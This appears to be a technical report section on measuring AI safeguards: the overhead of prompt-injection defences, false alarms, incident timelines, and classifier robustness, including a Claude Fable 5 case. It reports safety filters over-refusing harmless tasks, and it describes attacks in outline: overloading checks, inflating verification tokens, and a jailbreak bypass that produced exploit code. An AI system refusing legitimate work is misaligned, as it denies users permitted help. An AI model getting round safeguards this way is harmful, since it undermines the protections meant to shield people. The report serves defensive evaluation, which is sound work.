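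Smaller models are not always faster. Pal and colleagues wanted each check at Uber to take less than 100 ms for at least 90% of requests. Models hosted by outside companies couldn't do this consistently because of network and serving delays, so Uber ran its own. A model with 30 billion parameters had a median of 95 ms, while one with eight billion took 170 ms, because the larger model uses only about three billion parameters for each token. A three-billion-parameter model took 81 ms, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, compared with at least 99% for the 30-billion-parameter model Uber chose. The chosen model's median doesn't show that it met the 100 ms target for 90% of requests.

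Companies can save money by running an expensive guard only on what a cheap one flags. In *PGuard*'s tests, running a second large guard on every request raised serving costs to as much as 2.7 times those of the model alone. The cheap guard flagged only 0.2% of one set of harmless answers to simple instructions, so the expensive guard could skip the other 99.8%. Other versions of the cheap guard flagged 4% to 5% of harmless answers from real chatbot conversations, so the expensive guard would run about twenty times as often.

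Kumar and Sahaym measured ten defences for systems that look up documents, all on the same desktop CPU without a GPU. The table gives each defence's average delay per query and the share of clean documents it wrongly removed. They tested their own filter at three thresholds, and each version counts as one of the ten defences.

| Defence | Delay per query | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 ms | 0% |
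| DRS (compares a document with statistics of clean ones) | 0.37 ms | 10.3% |
| Duplicate check | 0.42 ms | 3.9% |
| Own filter, three thresholds | 6–12 ms | 2–3% |
| RAGDefender | 19 ms | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 125 ms | 24.4% |
| RAGuard | 487 ms | 9.8% |
| Predictability of the text | 503 ms | 0.3% |
| Contradictions between documents | 7,258 ms | 42.0% |

The slowest defence takes nearly 20,000 times as long as the fastest and wrongly removes four times as many clean documents. It uses a language model to check pairs of documents for contradictions, and the number of pairs grows from 45 for ten documents to 190 for twenty. A graphics processor would probably speed up the defences that use language models far more than the simple ones, so the time ratios hold only for machines without one. The study gives no percentiles for these delays.

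### Defences that restructure the agent's work

IPIGuard, a defence that plans an agent's tool calls before the agent reads outside text, roughly doubled the time per task and more than doubled the tokens. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for the figures given earlier, using an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Under the same attack, the agent used 14,605 input tokens and 560 output tokens per task with the defence, compared with 6,165 and 179 without it, and took 13.9 seconds instead of 7.1. The defence barely reduced utility, since the agent completed 67% of tasks without attacks, compared with 68% when undefended.

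Other researchers measured much higher overhead. In *AttriGuard*'s tests, tasks took 3.6 times as long with IPIGuard as with no defence on Llama 3.3 70B, and nine times as long on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Repeating the user's request should add almost no overhead, but measurements of it conflict. It raised the time by 22% with Gemini in those tests, while An and colleagues measured 66 seconds per task, about nine times the undefended time, and 107,000 input tokens. A few repeated sentences can't account for so many tokens, so the agent probably took many extra steps or the implementation differed.

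CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which can't use tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and checks where each value came from before using it in an action. The table compares AgentDojo results from AttriGuard, the 2025 taxonomy and *AgentSys* (2026).

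| Study | Model | Time per task, off → on | Tokens, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* | GPT-4o, no attack | 5.0 s → 17.3 s | 8,020 → 5,083 per task |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama 3.3 70B, under attack | 14.2 s → 105.4 s | 22,770 → 89,720 input per task |
| *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, under attack | 11.5 s → 165.5 s | 11,924 → 126,572 input per task |
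| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.82 million → 6.09 million in total |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that CaMeL uses 2.8 times the input tokens for the median task with GPT-4o. CaMeL can therefore use fewer tokens than an undefended system or more than ten times as many. Part of the variation comes from the setup. The study with the lowest token use switched off the parts of CaMeL that need manual configuration, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues left the tool descriptions out of their count. The choice of model also matters, because when a program fails, CaMeL returns an error message to the planning model, which then has to correct the program.

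Counting input and output tokens together can hide much of the delay, because a model processes its input largely in parallel but writes its output one token at a time. With Gemini, CaMeL increased output tokens 28-fold, from 811 to 22,727. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found a similar pattern for agents that operate a screen. On 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, CaMeL used 1.6 times the input tokens but 35 times the output. The reported cost was $5.40 with CaMeL and nothing without it, because it included only fees for externally hosted models and the main model was self-hosted.

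Checking each action with a language model adds less overhead than this, but the overhead still accumulates. *ToolFence* (2026) compared such a judge with its own system, which uses fixed rules for most actions and calls a judge only when the rules are inconclusive. Judging every action took 3.6 times as long as no defence, while the mixed system took 1.8 times as long and let slightly fewer attacks through (5.1% instead of 7.0%). Part of the time saved came from reusing earlier approvals. Without this reuse, the mixed system took 2.4 times as long as no defence and stopped no more attacks.

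Progent also enforces rules on actions, and its running time depends on who writes the rules. The 2025 taxonomy measured 5.0 seconds per task with no defence, 4.0 seconds with handwritten rules, and 16.4 seconds with rules written by a language model. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) puts Progent at 1.2 times the undefended time, and two other defences, Tool-Guard and DRIFT, at 3.7 and 7.3 times. Handwritten rules appear to add almost no overhead only because the measurements leave out the hours spent writing them.

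Some published figures need checking before use. According to the taxonomy, Task Shield, which calls a language model to check every tool call and its result, used an average of 766,000 tokens in 4.2 seconds on banking tasks, but 173,000 tokens in 28.2 seconds on office tasks. Either the banking checks ran in parallel on a very large scale or one of the measurements is wrong.

### Costs that timings leave out

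Computation may be the smallest part of the cost. Suppose the email filter costs a tenth of a cent per message to run and wrongly flags 2% of harmless mail. If a clerk paid $30 an hour spends five minutes on each false alarm, each one costs $2.50 to review. That averages five cents per harmless message, 50 times the cost of running the filter.

A false alarm may also make the user try again. If the system blocks each harmless attempt with an independent probability *F*, a user who keeps trying needs 1/(1 − *F*) attempts on average, so a 20% rate of false blocks increases computation by a quarter. In practice, a filter will often block the same text again, and the user will give up or ask a colleague for help.

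A defence can reduce total token use but increase the tokens used per completed task, if it leaves the agent completing far fewer tasks. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, counted tokens on simulated telecoms tasks. Choosing the agent's tools in advance reduced the total from 1.63 million to 0.68 million, the lowest of the defences compared. But the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 80.6% to 16.2%, so each completed task took about twice as many tokens as with no defence.

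A defence needs maintenance for as long as the system runs. *PGuard*'s guard has to be retrained for every model it protects, even a new one from the same family. Uber has to update the description of what each agent may do whenever the agent gets new tools or instructions. A company comparing two defences over a year should include this work, along with the memory each defence occupies even when nobody is using it.

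### Busy systems and deliberate overload

Laboratory timings usually come from a machine with little else to do. On a busy system, requests also wait for one another. If a filter needs *s* seconds per message and is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, a standard model of queues with random arrivals and varying service times gives an average delay of

*s* / (1 − ρ)

A filter that needs 50 ms per message can handle at most 20 messages a second. The average delay is 56 ms at two messages a second, 250 ms at 16 and one second at 19, so a test run only at two messages a second would not reveal the longer delays under heavier load.

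Servers often process several inputs together, which raises throughput but makes each input wait. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports that a small guard model handled 194 requests a second with a median delay of 480 ms and a 99th percentile of 900 ms. At that rate and delay, roughly 90 requests must have been in the system at any moment. Small guards can finish in about 10 ms when requests are timed one at a time, so delays measured with and without load can differ widely and both be accurate.

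The way testers generate traffic can also hide queues. In a test that always keeps eight requests in progress, a new one starts only when another finishes, so a slow defence receives fewer requests. Real users keep sending messages however slow the system is. Tests should therefore also send requests at a fixed rate and in sudden bursts, until the delay becomes unacceptable. Gate AI's evaluation didn't model bursts or newly started servers, and acknowledges that both would make the slowest cases slower.

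An attacker can slow down a service by triggering its most time-consuming checks, even if the defence blocks every attack. Suppose a quick filter takes 10 ms per message and sends 2% of harmless messages to a second check that takes 500 ms. Harmless messages then take 20 ms on average, so a server that receives 25 of them a second is busy half the time. A message written to trigger the second check takes 510 ms. Adding one such message a second raises the workload to 101% of capacity, and the queue grows for as long as the attacker continues. Attackers can also make the checks themselves take longer. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack that changed the tone of retrieved text and raised the number of tokens used for verification by up to 194%, while the final answer stayed the same.

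Limits on messages per sender and on time per check reduce the risk of overload, but the company must also decide what happens when a check runs out of time. If the system lets unchecked messages through, an attacker can overload the check and then send the real attack. If the system holds them back, the overload also stops legitimate messages. Testers should measure delay, detection and utility while the system is overloaded, and record whether it lets unchecked messages through or holds them back.

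## Records from deployed systems: false alarms, incidents and repair

The tests described so far used messages that somebody chose. Once the email assistant is in use, its logs record the mail that staff receive, in its true proportions, including whatever real attackers send. They also record events that laboratory tests seldom include, such as a user giving up after the filter holds back a contract, or the incident team noticing a leak two days late. But nobody has labelled the logged messages as attacks or harmless, so the company can count the filter's flags but cannot tell how many were right, and an attack the filter missed looks like ordinary mail.

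### From a flag rate to error rates

Suppose the filter flags 2,000 of the 100,000 messages that arrive in a month, a flag rate of 2%. The false-positive rate is slightly lower because some of the flagged messages were attacks. The company can estimate how many by asking people to label a random sample of them. If 10 of 200 sampled messages are attacks, the filter probably caught about 100 attacks that month and raised about 1,900 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 1.9%.

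Counting the missed attacks is much harder. Suppose the labellers also check 1,000 of the 98,000 messages that passed and find no attacks. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the passed messages, or 294 in the month, could still be attacks. The filter's detection rate could be from about 25% to 100%. Checking 10,000 messages and finding no attacks would raise the lower limit to about 77%, but few companies will pay people to read that many messages.

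Labellers usually find more attacks per hour among messages that scored just below the filter's threshold than among those that scored much lower. They can sample the first group more heavily and then weight each group's results by its size. The low-scoring group still needs a sample, because an attacker who has learned to evade the filter will write messages with very low scores.

Another way to find misses is to search for unfamiliar traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor does this for its guardrail, a small model that screens conversations for harmful content. A program measures how far each conversation lies from the ten most similar examples in the guardrail's training data, and groups the most unusual ones. Once a group has 30 members, a security team decides whether it represents a new kind of harm.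 This can reveal a widespread problem that nobody has named yet, but a single careful attacker may never produce the 30 similar conversations needed for a review.

Planted attacks avoid the labelling problem because the company already knows they are attacks. A tester could send the assistant emails written to make it forward a dummy file to an address the company owns. If the filter flags 45 of 50, its detection rate on these attacks is 90%, with a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. The result holds only for attacks like the planted ones. The tester also has to keep these messages out of the statistics on real attacks and out of the filter's training data.

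A company can test a new filter on live traffic before relying on it. In a silent deployment, the filter scores real messages and records what it would have flagged, but blocks nothing. Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers++, a newer version of its filters, this way. A silent deployment measures the flag rate without inconveniencing users, and testers can label samples of the messages to estimate the error rates. It can't show how people react to being blocked, because users have no reason to rephrase their requests and attackers have no reason to look for a way around the filter. For an agent, testers should also record the first flag in each task separately, since a filter that blocks might have ended the task there.

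### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Like its successor, Fable 5.1, it had misuse classifiers that passed flagged requests to an older model. Fable 5 passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. The restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards.

Anthropic set these classifiers to flag many requests that it knew were probably harmless. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who found a small gap in the classifiers would reach only low-risk material (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger than at any earlier launch. In biology, the classifiers blocked almost everything.

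At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If every session had 20 independent requests, a rate of 5% per session would correspond to about 0.26% per request. The average also includes users who never ask about security or biology.

Two security specialists reported false alarms from Fable. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected even innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Matt Suiche found that a request to write secure code set off the safeguards.

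*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the system passed 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. That is more than three times the launch figure for sessions, though a benchmark's mix of tasks differs from ordinary users'.

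Complaints are a poor measure of false positives, because only some affected users complain, and users can't complain about a safeguard they haven't noticed. Anthropic at first used hidden safeguards for some requests outside cybersecurity and biology. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 11 June, the company said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives, a claim that users had no way to check. It nevertheless called hidden safeguards the wrong trade-off, apologised, and made the fallback visible.

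A count of successful attacks also depends on definitions. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. The hacker counted any answer the model should have refused, while Anthropic counted only meaningful help with serious harm. A company that wants to compare incident counts between years has to use the same definition throughout.

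### The bypass and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior US officials. The government then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

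| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy raises concerns with officials |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the government's order |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | One user's automated requests to Fable 5 begin to fail |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 |
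| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time of the order. The time of the shutdown comes from Willison (2026), who had set a program to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. A customer can use a simple log like this to measure downtime without relying on the supplier.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This figure applies only to that technique, not to adapted versions of it. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The US government's CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to the Miami Herald, approved the new ones before the government lifted the controls.

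Legal steps determined most of the dates, so the intervals of under five hours and about 19 days are not reliable measures of how long Anthropic took to contain and repair the problem. The shorter interval measures how quickly Anthropic obeyed an order, and its starting point is disputed. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier notice of a security threat. But David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw the model, and that he refused.

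The 19 days are an upper limit on the repair time, because they included government testing and approval, and Anthropic's timeline doesn't give the date when the classifier was ready. The order could also have sped up the repair. Anthropic considered the bypass minor because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so it might have given the repair a lower priority without the order.

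These dates don't give the time to detect the bypass either, because that requires knowing when someone first used it. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used it. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said officials hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company.

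### Fewer flags or fewer false alarms?

Anthropic later narrowed both sets of classifiers. For biology, it rewrote the rules for what to flag, retrained the classifier on new data, and released it on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gave the same figure as the reduction in flags on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) applied it to medical or biology questions in general.

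An 85% drop in total flags differs from an 85% drop in false alarms. Suppose the old classifier raised 100 flags, 10 of them correct. If the total falls by 85% and all the correct flags remain, false alarms drop from 90 to 5, a reduction of 94%. If false alarms fall by 85% instead, to about 13, the total drops only to about 23. The total could also fall to 15 because the new classifier misses most of the harmful requests. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate.

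Anthropic describes the September update to its cybersecurity safeguards as blocking 60% fewer false positives, and also as intervening about 60% less often per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. A flag on such a request could be correct under the old policy but a false alarm under the new one. The number of flags would therefore have fallen even if the classifier had become no better at recognising harm.

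Evaluators can separate the two effects by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic and labeling all of it under one policy. Anthropic reports such a test in its September system card. It sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1's classifiers also caught essentially all the harmful requests in a separate test set.

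This is better evidence than a fall in the number of flags, but it has gaps. The sessions came from users of other models, who may do different work, and nobody reports how often the grading model was wrong. Anthropic's sample for its test of vulnerability searches came only from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so it could not include requests the probes missed.

### When each clock starts and stops

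To measure the times to detect, contain and repair, the incident team needs fixed starting and stopping points.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The attacker first succeeds | Someone recognises an incident |
| Time to contain | Someone recognises an incident | The last harmful action ends |
| Time to repair | The last harmful action ends | The new defence passes its tests and normal service returns |

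The date of the first successful attack is the hardest to establish because the team has to reconstruct it from logs. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate new attacks. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't tell whether an older attack began 31 days ago or a year ago. In that case, the team should record "at least 30 days" rather than "30 days".

A few long incidents can dominate the average. Suppose the company noticed nine attacks on the assistant last year, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 53 and 720 hours. The mean is 88 hours, although the team noticed eight of the nine attacks sooner. The median, 3 hours, describes a typical case better, but it would be the same if the team had taken 10 hours to notice the longest case instead of a month. The company should therefore also report the longest cases, since an attacker can steal far more files in a month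 than in a few hours.

Both figures leave out attacks that nobody noticed. If there were four of them, the true median would be 6 hours instead of 3, and the company couldn't calculate a mean. This bias can even make an improvement look like a failure. If a team starts searching old logs and discovers a leak from last spring, that very long case raises its average detection time.

When a tester plants attacks, the company knows when each one started and how many there were. Suppose a tester plants 20 attacks in a week-long exercise, and the team notices 12 within an hour, notices three more within a day, and misses the other five. The company can report that it noticed 60% within an hour and 75% within a day. It can also report a median detection time of under an hour without guessing when it would have found the rest.

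An evaluation should report time to contain together with the legitimate work lost. Switching off the whole assistant stops an attack in seconds, but also stops every harmless request. The suspension of Fable 5 was an extreme case because it withdrew the model from all users to close a narrow bypass. A team that disables only external forwarding may take ten minutes longer but leave most of the assistant working.

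### Repair from a few examples

Shorter repair times would matter less if each repair stopped only the exact attack that prompted it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a defence could learn to stop a whole family of jailbreaks from a handful of examples. They used six attack strategies and three language models, each with a filter on its inputs. Their most successful method had three steps:

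1. collect one successful attack for each strategy
2. have a language model write many similar attacks, with 1,000 attempts per strategy
3. fine-tune the filter on these attacks and an equal number of harmless queries

The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the filter had not seen. Averaged over both kinds of test, the success rate was 12% when the filter learned only from the original attacks, and about 1.3% with the full set of generated examples.

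All five repair methods in the study increased refusals of harmless queries, with fine-tuning increasing them the least. Peng and colleagues considered all the increases acceptable. They had reset the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep refusals at their old level on the training data, but refusals still rose slightly in the test. The harmless queries in both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals could rise further on a company's own mail, which the filter has never seen.

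The study measured how many examples a repair needs but did not measure how long it takes. It assumed that someone would notice the first successful attacks. The researchers also prepared the variants in advance, so no attacker searched the repaired filter for new weaknesses. Peng and colleagues note that rapid repair suits attacks in which each success does little harm, unlike a leak of contracts.

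Later systems automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that the established filter LlamaGuard-8B detected only 50%, 20% and 12% of jailbreaks in three styles. It proposed a guardrail that keeps adapting to new attacks by updating when an input looks unlike what it has seen before. Ming and colleagues object that a new kind of harmful request in ordinary language may never trigger such an update.

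Repair times from live use are available for a system at Sangfor. After the security team confirms a new threat, language models generate about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, check them, and retrain the guardrail. Many of the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, to limit false alarms. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over. Staff had previously handled three or four a month.

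These figures probably leave out the time taken to notice the threat, since an update starts only after the team has confirmed the threat and supplied at least 30 examples. Ming and colleagues write that each threat used to take from a few days to a couple of weeks. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the 40 to 90 hours given for manual work may count only working hours. That makes the comparison unclear, because the automated system can also run overnight.

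A team that can't wait a day for retraining may add a temporary defence, which can cause many false refusals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured several defences on 100 harmless prompts. With no effective defence, the model refused 8% of them. A separate guard model raised this to 26%, and an added instruction that primed the model to refuse raised it to 39%. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model with the added instruction refused 86%. Such an instruction takes minutes to add, so a team under pressure could easily choose it. The incident record should include the false refusals each temporary measure caused and the date the team removed it.

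### Matching the response to the harm

A team with several open reports has to decide which to repair first. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

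- **Capability gain.** How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth.** For how many different targets or tasks does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if it works together with other unrepaired jailbreaks, or if no repair is likely soon. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of the other answers.

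Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when, in this example, no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass also gave attackers nothing that other models didn't offer, which would put it at or near the bottom of the scale. The government evidently judged the risk differently. A supplier that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores, so an outside assessor should check them.

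Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This commitment doesn't limit how long confirmation can take, so evaluators should measure response time from when the report arrives and record the assessment time separately.

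The scale covers only jailbreaks for cyberattacks, but the email assistant's team could set similar targets for its own incidents. It might aim to contain any leak of confidential files within 15 minutes of the first report, and allow a week to fix a trick that makes the assistant write rude summaries. The company can then report the share of incidents at each level that met the target, instead of one average across all incidents.

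### Recovery drills

Real incidents are too rare and too varied to show reliably how well a team recovers. In a drill, a tester disables one defence without telling the incident team, sends planted attacks, and times the team's response. The tester should use a copy of the assistant with dummy files, or send only harmless test messages in the live system, and must be able to turn the defence back on at once. Here are invented results for the email assistant, with 100 planted attacks in each drill.

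| Defence disabled | Attacks that succeed | Time to notice | Time to restore normal service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | – |
| Input filter | 4 | 20 minutes | 3 hours |
| Action check | 4 | 26 hours | 5 hours |
| Hardened model, replaced by an ordinary one | 3 | Not within 7 days | – |

The other defences compensate well for the loss of any one if we count only successful attacks. A more serious weakness is how long some failures go unnoticed. The team soon noticed that the filter had stopped flagging mail, but after a week nobody had noticed that the assistant was running on the wrong model. An attacker would have had that week to find a way past the remaining defences.

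Drills should include partial failures as well as complete ones. When a filter stops recognising rare attacks, the number of flags hardly changes, but sending it regular test attacks can reveal the failure. Suppose the company sends one test attack an hour, and the filter normally catches 90% of them. Four misses in a row would happen by chance only about once every 15 months, so the company can treat them as an alarm. If the filter stopped detecting these attacks, the alarm would come within about four hours. The test attacks have to vary, or the filter may keep recognising them while it misses everything else.

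Some drills should start from damaged data instead of a disabled defence. The tester could add a harmless marker to the company's shared files, as a stand-in for a poisoned document, and ask the team to restore a clean copy. The team then has to find when the marker first appeared, choose a backup from before that date, and recover the legitimate work staff have done since. Before stopping the clock, the tester should rerun the fixed set of attacks and a set of ordinary requests, because the restore may have removed the assistant's latest filter update along with the marker.

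## Weighing the measures against one another

Few frameworks are best on every measure, so a company that has measured detection, response time, overhead and resilience still has to weigh the results against one another. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested six filters for AI systems that act in the physical world and found a consistent trade-off between protection, usability and efficiency. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful real example because the company has published results on robustness, computing overhead and refusals for several versions of the defence.

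### The 2025 system

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics, and a language model generates training examples from it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two versions in different ways.

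About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the early version, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model gives. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical.

The later version used smaller models and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In its main test, which was automated and used attacks prepared in advance, the share of successful attempts fell from 86% to under 5%. Neither version had both the result against human attackers and the low overhead, so combining one figure from each would describe a system that nobody tested.

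The rise in refusals amounts to 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider set of weapons, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%. The 23.7% overhead is estimated from token prices, so it doesn't measure delay. The estimate assumes about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens per exchange, and a service with short questions and long answers would have a different overhead.

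### Four designs compared

In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four designs:

- The previous system has one classifier for inputs and another for outputs.
- The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own.
- The two-stage design sends everything through a small exchange classifier, which passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one.
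- The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's own internal calculations. For suspicious exchanges, it combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

An attack counts as a serious success here if it obtained answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

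| Design | Computation (previous system = 100%) | Serious successes per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

### What two stages cost

Let the larger classifier cost 1 unit per exchange and the smaller one *c* units, and let a share *e* of all exchanges go on to the larger one. The average cost per exchange is

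*c* + *e*

In the two-stage design, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the two-stage design uses an average of 0.333 + 0.10 = 0.433 units, less than half of what running the large classifier on everything would use. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total.

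The developers could therefore save the most computation in the first stage. Halving the share of traffic passed on would reduce the total by only 12%, but a first stage that used almost no computation would reduce it by 77%. The probe adds almost none because the guarded model has already done most of the computation it needs. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the final design uses roughly 0.055 units, an eighth of 0.433. The reported computation fell by the same factor, from 27.8% to 3.5%.

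The two-stage design cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier, but only part of that saving came from using two stages. The newer version of the large classifier would have cut computation by a factor of three on its own.

A second stage can't catch an attack that the first stage fails to flag. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second flags 95% of those, the system detects about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the threshold of their small first-stage classifier low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

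### A percentage of what?

The final design's 3.5% is a share of the previous system's computation, not of the guarded model's. If the previous system added 23.7% to the guarded model's computation, as in the 2025 estimate, the final design adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The overhead fell nearly thirtyfold, rather than the sevenfold that comparing 23.7% directly with 3.5% would suggest.

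The change in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, which compares the final design's 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. Compared with the previous system in the 2026 comparison, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is 32%. Compared with the two-stage design, refusals rose by more than a third. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but it is the share of all traffic flagged during a one-month silent deployment.

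### One success in 198,000 attempts

The success rates in the comparison rest on very few successes. When successes are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

e^(−λ) λ^*k* / *k*!

The 95% interval contains the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For one success, it runs from 0.03 to 5.6. Dividing both endpoints by the number of attempts gives an interval for the success rate.

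| Design | Successes | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so we can compare the counts directly. If the previous system and the final design were equally vulnerable and attackers succeeded 14 times in total, the final design would account for at most one of those successes about 15% of the time, because it received fewer attempts. The evidence that the final design is more robust than the two-stage design is weaker still. At the two-stage design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one success about 48% of the time.

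The three newer designs, which all read questions and answers together, had a combined 8 successful attacks in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the previous system, a result this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. That is moderate evidence for reading the two together, but it doesn't help to rank the three designs. Confirming a difference as small as 5 versus 9 successes per million would take roughly eight million attempts on each design. These calculations are optimistic because they treat successes as independent, and one skilled person may find several related attacks.

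### Rounds that differed in other ways

The guarded model changed between rounds along with the classifiers. The previous system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two designs guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model matters much, because earlier work suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

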